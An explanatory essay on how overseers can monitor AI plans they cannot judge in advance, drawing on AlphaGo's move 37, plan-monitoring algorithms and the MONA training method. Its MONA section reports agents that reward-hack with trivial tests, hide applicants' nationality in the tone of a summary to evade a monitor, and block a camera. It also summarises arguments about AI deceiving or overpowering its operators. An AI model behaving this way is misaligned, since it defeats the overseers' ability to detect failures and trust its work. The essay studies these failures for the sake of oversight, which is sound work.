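# Monitoring the execution of AI plans that the overseer cannot understand in advance

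## The problem: judging a plan by what it does

Execution monitoring means comparing what happens while a plan runs with what should happen if the plan is to succeed. Engineers do this in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, mostly for plans that someone on the staff could have written. The task changes when the plan comes from an AI system, the *planner*, that people use because it finds courses of action they would not have found themselves. The *overseer* is the person, team or other system that answers for the consequences and can stop the plan. A plan is *opaque* if the overseer cannot judge its merit by reading it before it runs. The open question is how much the overseer can still learn by watching an opaque plan run.

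### Move 37

The best-known opaque decision by a machine is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In game 2, Lee put a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo replied with move 37, a black stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they know it well from positions nearer the edge. On the fifth line, it leaves the opponent a large strip of territory in exchange for influence over the centre, and most professionals thought that was a bad trade.

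Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some viewers thought the move was a glitch. According to a Manning textbook on Go programming, Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating in English, took the stone off his demonstration board and looked around as if to check it. The next day he said he still did not really understand the mechanics of the move. Lee thought for 12 minutes according to the textbook, and for more than 15 according to Kenneth Regan's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, which compares the move to a beginner's. After the match, Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move.

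To see what that number means, one has to know that AlphaGo contained two main neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on examples. The policy network proposes moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how they trained it on 30 million positions from human games, until it picked the human player's actual move 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, and it learned this from games that the program played against itself. A search procedure joins the two by playing out many possible continuations. At each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the largest value of

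Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions it led to. When time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often. A move with a tiny P gets almost no bonus from the second term, so the search will try it often only if its Q is high. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* also concludes that the estimated value must have been very high to outweigh so low a probability.

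So the 1 in 10,000 figure measured how rarely humans would play the move, not how good it was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, the one game AlphaGo lost. A monitor that flagged moves humans almost never play would have flagged two of the most admired moves of the match.

Accounts differ on when move 37 was shown to be good. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says it was about a hundred moves later, when the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is not a neutral witness, but others also soon saw the move's value. Within a day, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, could explain how the shoulder hit had made sense of an oddly early move 15. Regan is more reserved, because the move did not win the game by itself and one expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, while AlphaGo's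 own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage. Regan asks whom one could consult to settle the matter, apart from AlphaGo. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) gave a partial answer by analysing the game with KataGo, a separate and stronger program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its estimate pointed to a win from the midway point, Hassabis told reporters, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead (*AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*, American Go E-Journal, 2016). An overseer who wanted to know who was winning during the game had to rely on the planner's own estimate.

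A plan can be strange and still be checkable in advance. Hassabis also credits AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, with a "Move 37 moment" for finding a new way to multiply matrices. A mathematician can check by algebra that the method gives the right product before anyone uses it. Nobody could have done an equivalent check on Move 37 itself, a stone placed on the fifth line.

### An impossible task

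*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the overseer's problem in an automated plant, where an operator monitors whether the computer is working properly. The computer decides faster than the operator and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not adequate for these decisions, the operator has no clear standard for accepting or rejecting them. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

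Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A computer that nearly always works is such a source. Having the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her remedy was an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm itself has failed. For the overseer of an opaque plan, most of the thinking therefore has to happen before the plan starts. Someone must decide in advance which observations would count against it and set an automatic device to watch for them.

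One could avoid the impossible task by requiring the computer to make decisions with methods and at a speed that the operator can follow. Bainbridge considered this but noted that such methods may not be the most efficient. Under this rule, AlphaGo would not have played move 37.

Her paper also contains a more promising idea, in a passage about devices that catch operators' mistakes. She advised designers to check the effects of actions, except where the exact sequence of operations matters, because such checks require no assumptions about the operator's strategy. The same reasoning applies equally well when people check machines, although she also warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

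### Expecting a result without knowing the steps

Checking a plan by its effects requires some expectation of what those effects should be, and an overseer can have one without being able to follow the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a chess spectator can expect the former world champion Garry Kasparov to beat a weaker opponent without being able to guess Kasparov's moves. The spectator knows that Kasparov is trying to win and believes he is strong enough to do it.

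Some ignorance of the moves is unavoidable. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses this argument to show that the builders of a superhuman player cannot foresee its exact moves, though they can still foresee that it will try to win. The stronger they believe the program to be, the more confident they can be of the result and the less confident of the next move. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Taken at face value, the proof only limits the prediction of actions, which is a limit an overseer can accept.

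Ratings turn the expectation into a number. On the Elo scale, which Silver and colleagues used to compare Go programs, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating gap of 230 points gives the stronger player 79%. The formula uses only past results and ignores openings and tactics. The figure may justify backing the stronger player, but it applies to games in general, so a spectator at move 100 cannot use it to determine whether this game is one of the 21% that the favourite loses. Similarly, a good track record is a reason to start a plan, but an overseer needs evidence from the current run to notice that it is one of the bad ones.

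In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You can predict that you will arrive at the airport even though you cannot predict any of the turns. You could also tell, without a map, that something had probably gone wrong if your flight left in twenty minutes and the car was surrounded by fields.

### The terms, with one delivery

Suppose a bakery must deliver a wedding cake to a hotel across the river by four o'clock, and the manager lets a scheduling program choose the route. The program sends the van north, away from the hotel, to a depot where a second driver takes over the delivery. The program is the planner and the manager is the overseer. The plan is opaque because the manager cannot see why going north should help.

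The plan is based on a *domain model*, which describes the possible actions, what each requires and what each changes. For example, driving across a bridge requires the bridge to be open and changes which bank the van is on. The program has such a model in its database, and the manager has a rougher one from experience. The manager can use this rougher model to watch for several things.

- A *milestone* is a checkable state of affairs that the plan should reach by a certain point, for example the cake being on the hotel's side of the river by half past three.
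- An *invariant* is a condition that must hold at every moment, whatever the plan is. The cake has to stay below 8°C on any route.
- A *forecast* is what the planner, or a model of the plan, predicted before the start for some quantity that one can measure. Here the program predicted arrival at the depot at ten past two.
- An *anomaly* is an observation that is improbable under a stated model of normal execution. If the firm's vans hardly ever stand still for twenty minutes and this one does, that is an anomaly.

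The manager can apply all of these without learning why the van went north. They can also give different results. A van that reaches the depot at 2.25 has missed its forecast but may still make the milestone. A van that stands still may be waiting for the second driver, as planned, so the manager should look into the anomaly but can't yet conclude that there is a fault.

### Two kinds of novelty

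The manager knows what each action in the depot plan does. Vans drive, and drivers load and unload them. Only the combination of these actions is new to the manager. Move 37 is the clearest example of this. The rules of Go fix the immediate effect of placing a stone, and both players see the whole board, so any spectator could have updated the position correctly after the move. The commentators lacked only a reliable evaluation of where the move would lead.

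Now suppose the program has the depot freeze the cake with liquid nitrogen so that it can travel in an ordinary van. Nobody at the bakery knows what this does to sugar icing. The action has effects outside the overseer's domain model, and the manager's earlier checks do not cover them. The temperature stays far below 8°C and the van crosses the river on time, but the icing cracks. Someone could easily check the icing, but it has not occurred to anyone that it is at risk.

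Hassabis draws a similar contrast when he says that finding a new strategy in Go, as AlphaGo did, falls short of inventing a game as deep as Go. His point is about creativity, but the contrast also matters to an overseer because a new strategy within fixed rules does not change what is worth measuring. Outside games, the boundary is less clear. It depends on who is watching, since a confectioner who has frozen icing before would already include the nitrogen in their model. Two familiar actions may also interact in a way that the model omits.

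### Three ways of going wrong

A plan that was sound when it started can fail because one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, the police might close a bridge that a later step requires to be open. In such cases, the overseer's best hope is to know which assumptions the remaining steps depend on.

A plan can also be wrong from the start because the planner was mistaken. Perhaps the bridge has been too weak for vans since last year and the program's map is out of date. From the bakery, this looks much like a police closure, since in both cases the van is late and on the wrong bank. After a closure, the manager can sensibly ask the same program for another route. But if the map is out of date, the new route may be wrong too, because the program will use the same map to plan it.

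The third possibility is that the plan serves the wrong objective. Suppose the program minimises the time until a driver scans the parcel as delivered. It sends the driver to the hotel's loading bay, where the driver scans the box at ten to four and leaves it in the sun. Every forecast about the van comes true, and the plan scores excellently on the planner's own measure. Only a check based on what the bakery wanted, a fresh cake in the hands of the kitchen staff, would show the failure.

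Most of this does not arise in Go. The rules do not change during a game, the objective is exact, and the nearest thing to a surprise from the world is an unexpected reply from the opponent. The planner can still misjudge the position, as AlphaGo did in game 4. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents to avoid plans that people cannot follow, argues that move 37 was very good because the reward in Go, the score that training maximises, is perfectly specified. Where the reward may be wrong, the paper argues, a strategy that nobody understands may be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that the reward fails to penalise because it lies outside familiar situations. It adds that we cannot in general assume that people will notice they are in this situation, or be able to tell which kind of strategy they have.

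## Deciding whether to run a plan nobody understands

If people cannot tell a brilliant plan from a broken one by inspecting it, the simplest policy is to run only plans that someone can understand. The overseer then gives up whatever the other plans would have achieved. The alternative is to run some opaque plans and monitor them, after making the checks that do not depend on understanding them.

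Having a person read and sign off every plan may provide little oversight if that person cannot understand the plans. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that someone who only approves what a computer has already decided provides a "veneer of human oversight". They argue that oversight means little unless the overseer understands the system well enough to detect its failures. Instruments can supply part of that understanding, as a speedometer does for a driver.

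### Allowing only plans the overseer can follow

MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, is meant to stop an AI agent from learning opaque plans in the first place. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and the training process strengthens those that led to a high total reward. In situation s₁, the agent learns to pick the action a₁ that maximises

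r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …].

Here r is the reward for a single step, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Opaque plans come from the bracket. A strange first step gets credit for a good result many steps later, whether or not any person sees the connection. MONA deletes the bracket and puts a judgement in its place, so that the agent maximises

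r(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁),

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

Training then goes one step at a time. The agent acts, and the overseer rates the action by predicting its results rather than observing them. Training adjusts the agent using only that rating and the immediate reward. Under MONA, the bakery's scheduling program would earn credit for sending the van north only if the manager, asked before it left, thought this would help. If the cake then arrived early, the program would get no extra credit for having sent the van north.

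MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not want. The multi-step kind takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both and changing only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

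In one setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve programming problems. It first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but scored poorly on proper tests it had never seen. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the unseen tests. The model was already too good at such problems, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer, and they think this subtly changed what it explored.

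The loan experiment matters more to an overseer who hopes to read plans. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and that an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the agent's performance collapsed. The MONA agent's performance did not, and it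 scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden code. The monitor's penalty may therefore not be why the agent used the code. The researchers suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a toy grid world. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, which earns it 1 point, and it loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference using the published code and added several kinds of learned approval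 to test how much approval can depend on outcomes before MONA's protection fails.

The loan experiment shows one way approval can fail. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval. The agent soon went back to encoding nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Approval has to be based on what the overseer expects, not on actual results.

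MONA also does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers from a list. The agent still has an incentive to make its next action look good to whoever rates it. The designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA agents will not learn excellent strategies that nobody understands, and that something like move 37 would be hard or impossible to reach. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because they thought people could still detect and patch those systems' failures. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. They prove that if the approval scores correctly reflect how well an expert would do after each possible action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. The agent always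 takes the action that the expert would rate highest, which the expert may not have thought of, but the expert must be able to recognize that the action is good when shown it.

### Proof that no schedule does better

An overseer willing to run opaque plans can sometimes get a proof that a plan is the best available. Suppose the bakery has 10 hours of oven time and 14 hours of decorating time on Saturday, and can sell everything it makes.

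| | Oven hours | Decorating hours | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding cake | 2 | 5 | £80 |
| Birthday cake | 1 | 2 | £40 |
| Tray of pastries | 1 | 1 | £30 |

The program proposes four birthday cakes, six trays of pastries and no wedding cakes. The manager can confirm that this uses exactly 10 oven hours and 14 decorating hours and earns £340. Leaving out the most profitable product still looks odd. The manager tries one wedding cake, one birthday cake and seven trays of pastries, which earns £330, but there are many more combinations, and one of them might earn more than £340.

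The program now supplies two more numbers, £20 for an oven hour and £10 for a decorating hour. At these rates, the time in a wedding cake costs 2 × 20 + 5 × 10 = £90, the time in a birthday cake £40, and the time in a tray £30. No product earns more than its time costs. All the time the bakery has is worth 10 × 20 + 14 × 10 = £340, so no schedule can earn more than £340. With w, b and t for the numbers of wedding cakes, birthday cakes and trays, the whole proof fits on one line:

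80w + 40b + 30t ≤ 90w + 40b + 30t = 20(2w + b + t) + 10(5w + 2b + t) ≤ 340.

Mathematicians call such a problem a linear programme, because profit and hours grow in proportion to the quantities. The two rates solve a companion problem, the *dual*. Every linear programme that has a best solution also has rates that prove the solution is best. With ten thousand products, the manager could not find the best schedule by hand, but a simple program could check the proof with one multiplication per table entry. The manager need not know where the rates came from. When the answer must be in whole units, as with vans and drivers, the rates may prove only that a plan is close to the best, and nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof that the best plan is optimal.

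The proof covers only the numbers in the table. If the decorator actually needs three hours for a birthday cake, or customers want only two trays of pastries, the schedule may be poor even though the arithmetic is correct. The table also leaves out that a hotel orders a wedding cake every month and will go elsewhere if the bakery refuses this one. A commenter under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a buyer who receives a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer could not tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about those values.

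### Rehearsal in simulation

Where there is no proof, an overseer can first run the plan in a model of the world. NASA did this in December 2025 for two drives on Mars by its rover Perseverance, along routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Radio signals take too long for anyone to steer the rover from Earth, so human planners normally send it a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, which operates the rover, describes how Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210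 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

JPL says the rehearsal was meant to make sure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, which is a narrower check than whether the route was safe. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the way. Even so, the engineers made one of their few changes because of ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. These gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier one, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

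A simulator that uses the planner's map will not reveal mistakes caused by errors in that map. In the bakery's case, if the map shows a sound bridge but the real one is weak, the simulated van will cross it without trouble. The ground-level pictures helped because they were independent of the planner's data. The rehearsal also could not determine the rover's exact route, because the rover picks its own path between waypoints. According to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the human planners use an animation tool to understand why the rover chose one path over another.

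Experienced drivers could look at these routes on a map and object, so the routes were not opaque. The drives are a good example of how to rehearse a machine's plan, but we can learn little from them about whether success in simulation is a good reason to trust a plan that nobody can judge. Also, if the planner may revise an opaque plan until it succeeds in simulation, a capable search will tend to find plans that work only because of errors in the simulator. The overseer can reduce this risk by testing the final plan in a second simulator that the planner has never used.

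### Small trials

A trial tests the plan against parts of the world that nobody thought to model. If the bakery had frozen one cake with liquid nitrogen on Thursday, it would have found the cracked icing in its own kitchen rather than at the hotel. But success on a small scale can mislead in several ways.

Small trials usually miss rare failures. If a plan goes wrong in one delivery out of a hundred, twenty trial deliveries will all succeed 82% of the time. It takes about 300 deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running the plan at full scale can also have effects that a small trial doesn't. Liquid nitrogen displaces air as it boils off, so freezing one cake with it may be harmless, while freezing two hundred in a closed room could suffocate the staff.

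Testing the parts separately doesn't test how they combine. In another example from the discussion under Wentworth's post, a company can launch a product only once, and the product works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If each part independently has a 99% chance of being right, the product has a 37% chance of working. Stopping a trial early can have the opposite effect and make a good plan look bad. For example, if the van drives north for twenty minutes and then turns back, the trial only makes the cake late.

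The planner may also behave differently when more is at stake. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that some dangerous behaviour may first appear when an AI system could actually overpower its operators. A system that would try to overpower them only if it expected to succeed has no reason to try in a toy setting. Yudkowsky also expects that sudden gains in ability will cause many such problems to appear at about the same time.

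In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there is a critical attempt that has to succeed, but argues that people can learn something beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of the failures they fear, including an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Christiano also expects early powerful systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects. If that is right, people can learn a good deal about a project by testing each task, though the hundred-part product is a reason to be cautious about combining them.

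### Whether checking is easier than producing

All these checks assume that judging a plan takes less ability than making one. Farquhar and colleagues also assume this when they let an overseer approve a step in a plan that the overseer could not have completed alone. The assumption holds in some cases. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points to Sudoku and to a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but which anyone can quickly try out.

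Yudkowsky denies that this carries over to AI plans powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI. Such a plan acts on the real world, which people only partly understand. If people could not have made the plan themselves, the AI knows something they do not, at least that these actions lead to that result, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything else the actions will do. An AI whose plans people can fully check in advance must be much weaker than people in the relevant field. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

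The argument applies only when the overseer must check all of a plan's consequences before it runs. It doesn't apply to factoring, because a correct answer has no further consequences that matter to the person checking. The argument also applies only when waiting to see the results is too risky. People in the thirteenth century would have felt the cold air soon after someone switched the machine on. So Yudkowsky's reasoning is strongest against plans whose first bad result cannot be undone, and much weaker against a plan that the overseer can start, watch and stop.

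Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" and appeals to experience in research and development, where he thinks checking is far easier than producing in almost every field. That experience settles the matter only if AI plans are like the work that engineers and scientists review now. Those reviewers can run experiments, ask for explanations and reject what they still do not understand. They rarely review work by someone far more capable than themselves who is trying to fool them. They are also comfortable relying on review largely because they are allowed to miss some errors. Mathematicians, for example, accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error.

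Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objects that people overlook faults even in things they have paid for and use every day. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house deeply, he would find faults he would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that buyers do not notice. One of his examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows cold air at its owner and pumps room air out through the hose, so warm air from outside seeps in to replace it. The owner feels the cold air and may never think about the warm air entering the rest of the house.

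Wentworth's argument holds only if such faults are common and serious and buyers have no easy way to learn where to look. One commenter questions how much the faults matter, since a purchase only has to improve the buyer's life, not be the best possible. Another argues that reviewers can send back work they are unsure about, so the only danger is work they are wrongly sure about. The commenter thinks this is rare with good reviewers, but it is hard to know how rare because unnoticed faults aren't counted.

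Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker once a plan is running and the overseer can still stop it, but Wentworth's is not. The bakery manager who watched the clock and the temperature of the frozen cake had good instruments but missed the icing. Asking a confectioner beforehand what could go wrong with a cake at that temperature would have helped, just as looking at pictures that the planner had never seen helped the rover drivers.

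## Writing down what the rest of the plan depends on

The confectioner could have named one thing that the nitrogen plan depended on. Most plans depend on many things, and an overseer who does not understand the plan can hardly list them. A computer can list them without anyone understanding why the plan works, if it has the plan and the domain model in a form it can process. It works backwards from the goal and, for each step, derives the facts that the remaining steps need.

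### Shakey and PLANEX

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used this approach around 1970 for Shakey, a mobile robot with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A program called STRIPS made the robot's plans, and another called PLANEX supervised them. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that a real robot's actions may not have their intended effects and that its sensors may be inaccurate. Making a new plan after every step would solve much of this, but STRIPS took two to twelve minutes to find plans of four to seven steps.

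STRIPS describes each action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. From these descriptions, the system works out a set of facts for every step, called a *kernel*. The kernel of step 3 contains the facts that step 3 and the later steps need but do not make true themselves. If all of these facts are true, the robot can start at step 3 and reach the goal, whatever happened before.

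After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal backwards and continues from the latest step whose kernel is true. It therefore repeats steps that failed and skips steps that have become unnecessary. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that has to push a box under a window and climb on it to close the window. If another box is already there, PLANEX uses that one instead. STRIPS occasionally produces plans with a detour in which some steps exactly undo others. PLANEX skips these steps because the kernel of a later step is already true, although it cannot judge the plan as a whole.

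### Carrying the goal back through the plan

Early monitors such as PLANEX got their conditions as a by-product of the way the planner worked. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, gave a definition that applies to any sequence of actions, wherever it came from. For a plan a₁, …, aₘ with goal G, the condition at step i is

Gᵢ = R[G holds after aᵢ, …, aₘ, and each of aᵢ, …, aₘ is possible when its turn comes].

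R stands for *regression*, which turns a statement about the future into an equivalent statement about the present. With actions described as in STRIPS, it is simple set arithmetic. If N is the set of facts needed after an action, the set needed before it is

(N − the facts the action makes true) ∪ the facts the action requires.

This works only if the action makes none of the facts in N false. If it does, the plan cannot succeed.

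Suppose the bakery delivers the wedding cake in the obvious way, by loading it, driving over the bridge and unloading it.

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | van at bakery, cake at bakery | cake in van | cake at bakery |
| Drive | van at bakery, bridge open | van at hotel | van at bakery |
| Unload | van at hotel, cake in van | cake at hotel | cake in van |

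The goal is "cake at hotel". Unloading makes this true, so the computer removes it and puts in what unloading requires. Before the last step, the plan therefore needs

- van at hotel, cake in van.

Driving makes "van at hotel" true, so that fact drops out. "Cake in van" stays, because driving does not put a cake in a van. Driving itself requires the van at the bakery and an open bridge, so before the drive the plan needs

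- cake in van, van at bakery, bridge open.

Loading takes care of "cake in van" and has its own requirements, which leaves

- cake at bakery, van at bakery, bridge open.

These conditions belong to this particular plan. A landmark, by contrast, is a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point.

### Deviations that matter and deviations that do not

"Bridge open" is on the lists for loading and driving but not for unloading. If the police close the bridge while the driver is loading the cake, the plan has failed, even though the loading went perfectly. If they close it after the van has crossed, the closure doesn't affect the rest of the plan. It does affect how the van gets home, but the goal doesn't include the return trip.

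Fritz and McIlraith's monitoring procedure generalises the one in PLANEX:

1. Observe the current state, and finish if the goal holds.
2. Otherwise, check the conditions from the last step back to the first.
3. At the first condition that holds, carry out the corresponding action and return to 1.
4. If no condition holds, make a new plan.

If a colleague has already put the cake in the van, the procedure starts with the drive. If the driver reaches the hotel and finds the cake is still at the bakery, none of the three conditions holds, because the plan has no step for driving back.

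Fritz and McIlraith proved that the procedure carries out action aᵢ if and only if the rest of the plan from aᵢ onwards is valid in the actual state and the plan would not be valid from any later starting point. A plan is valid if every action will be possible in its turn and the goal will hold at the end. So if the model and the observations are correct, the monitor abandons a plan exactly when the plan can no longer work. An overseer can use this as an alarm and decide separately whether to stop altogether.

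The same method would work for the plan that sends the van north to a depot. The manager would still not know why going north helps, but the lists would include the second driver being at the depot until the handover, and would leave out the first van afterward.

Many systems use a simpler check, comparing each action's expected effects with what happened. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes one such program, which makes a new plan whenever an action fails. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, let the designers choose which effects of each action matter enough to check. In their simulated sea rescue, waves can knock survivors off the boat, and the boat's program detects the loss only when it delivers fewer people to the base than it had recorded as on board. Losing a passenger is not an effect of sailing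 one cell further, so a check on that action's effects would not reveal it. If the program had worked backward from the goal of delivering the survivors, its list of conditions to check would have included "survivor on board" at every step of the voyage. With a sensor for that condition, it could have detected the loss when the wave struck.

### Whether the plan is still the best one

A plan can still be valid when it is no longer worth following. Fritz and McIlraith give the example of a buyer who can choose between two markets. Suppose, with invented prices, that the bakery's buyer plans to go to the near market, where the driving costs £10 and butter costs £5 a kilo. At the far market, the driving costs £20 and butter costs £4 a kilo. For 8 kilos, the near market is cheaper, at £50 against £52. If the bakery then finds that it needs 12 kilos, the near market costs £70 and the far one £68.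 The original plan would still get the butter, so checking the conditions for validity would not reveal that it is now the more expensive choice.

To detect the change, the monitor needs a record of the alternatives. Fritz and McIlraith use a planner based on A* search, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost, using estimates that never exceed the true cost. When the search finds the best plan, it leaves other partial plans unfinished, some because their estimated cost was no lower and some because they were impossible at the time. Any other way of reaching the goal has to begin with one of these. The system keeps them all and uses regression to express each one's cost and requirements in terms of the current facts.

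When something unexpected happens, Fritz and McIlraith's algorithm, Monoplex, finds which facts differ from the prediction and recalculates only the formulas that mention them. If an alternative is now possible and has a lower estimate than the current plan, it triggers replanning. Otherwise it continues with the current plan, and they proved that the rest of that plan is then the best one available. Some changes need no calculation. If just driving to a third market costs £100, the search will have dropped that market before considering its butter price, so no formula mentions that price.

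Monoplex was compared with planning again from scratch in 2,574 tests on shopping problems of this kind, each of which changed one fact or number. Monoplex was 209 times faster on average and slower in only 8 cases. In a second domain it was about 140 times faster. It confirmed the old plan as still the best in 1,785 of the shopping tests and found it invalid in 105. In the other 684 it called for a new plan, but in 340 of these, replanning showed that the old plan was still the best. These false alarms occur because a low estimate does not guarantee that the alternative is cheaper, or even leads to the goal.

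The overseer of an opaque plan will often be unable to monitor whether it is still the best plan. The overseer can derive the conditions for the plan's validity from the plan and a domain model alone. Monitoring whether the plan is still the best also requires the planner's record of the alternatives it rejected, with estimates that are never too high. A language model that only writes out a plan leaves no such record.

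### Which checks are worth paying for

So far, the monitor has been able to see every relevant fact for free. In practice, someone may have to phone the bridge keeper. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, calculates when a check is worth its cost. The value of checking a condition just before a point B in the plan is

Pr(B) × (v(π_B) − v(π_fail)).

Here Pr(B) is the probability that the condition has failed by then, v(π_B) is the value of the best alternative from B, and v(π_fail) is the value of what one can still do after running into the failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bridge is closed. A driver who learns this at the last junction loses £20 on a detour, and one who finds out at the barrier loses £80. Checking at the junction therefore saves £60 if the bridge is closed, which makes the check worth 0.05 × £60 = £3. The driver should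 make a £1 phone call but should not pay someone £5 to go and look.

Calling to check the bridge before the van leaves the bakery might save a little more, because the detour from there is shorter. But the bridge could close or reopen between the call and the van's arrival. If the driver will phone from the junction anyway, the earlier call adds very little. The best time for one check therefore depends on which others will follow.

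This makes the problem extremely hard to solve exactly. For one plan with only three steps, Boutilier's computer took 2.7 hours to find the best checking policy, and for another he gave up after 21 hours. Solving the problem separately for each condition and combining the answers took under six seconds for the first plan. The resulting decisions were on average within 5% of the best achievable value, although the worst were about 15% off. With this method, a plan with 400 steps took about four hours.

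Considering the conditions separately can hide a high overall risk. If each of twenty conditions has a 97% chance of holding, all of them will hold only 54% of the time, so it may be right to abandon a plan even when no single condition looks worrying. One of the two versions of Boutilier's method approximately corrects for this. Both assume that the conditions fail independently, which is wrong if one flood can close two bridges. They also require failure probabilities and the value of a fallback at every stage, and these may be guesses for an unfamiliar plan.

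Boutilier also suggests concentrating on "critical points", after which abandoning the plan has much worse consequences. This is easier to apply to an opaque plan, because the manager needs only a rough idea of the fallbacks to see that they should ask about the bridge before the last junction.

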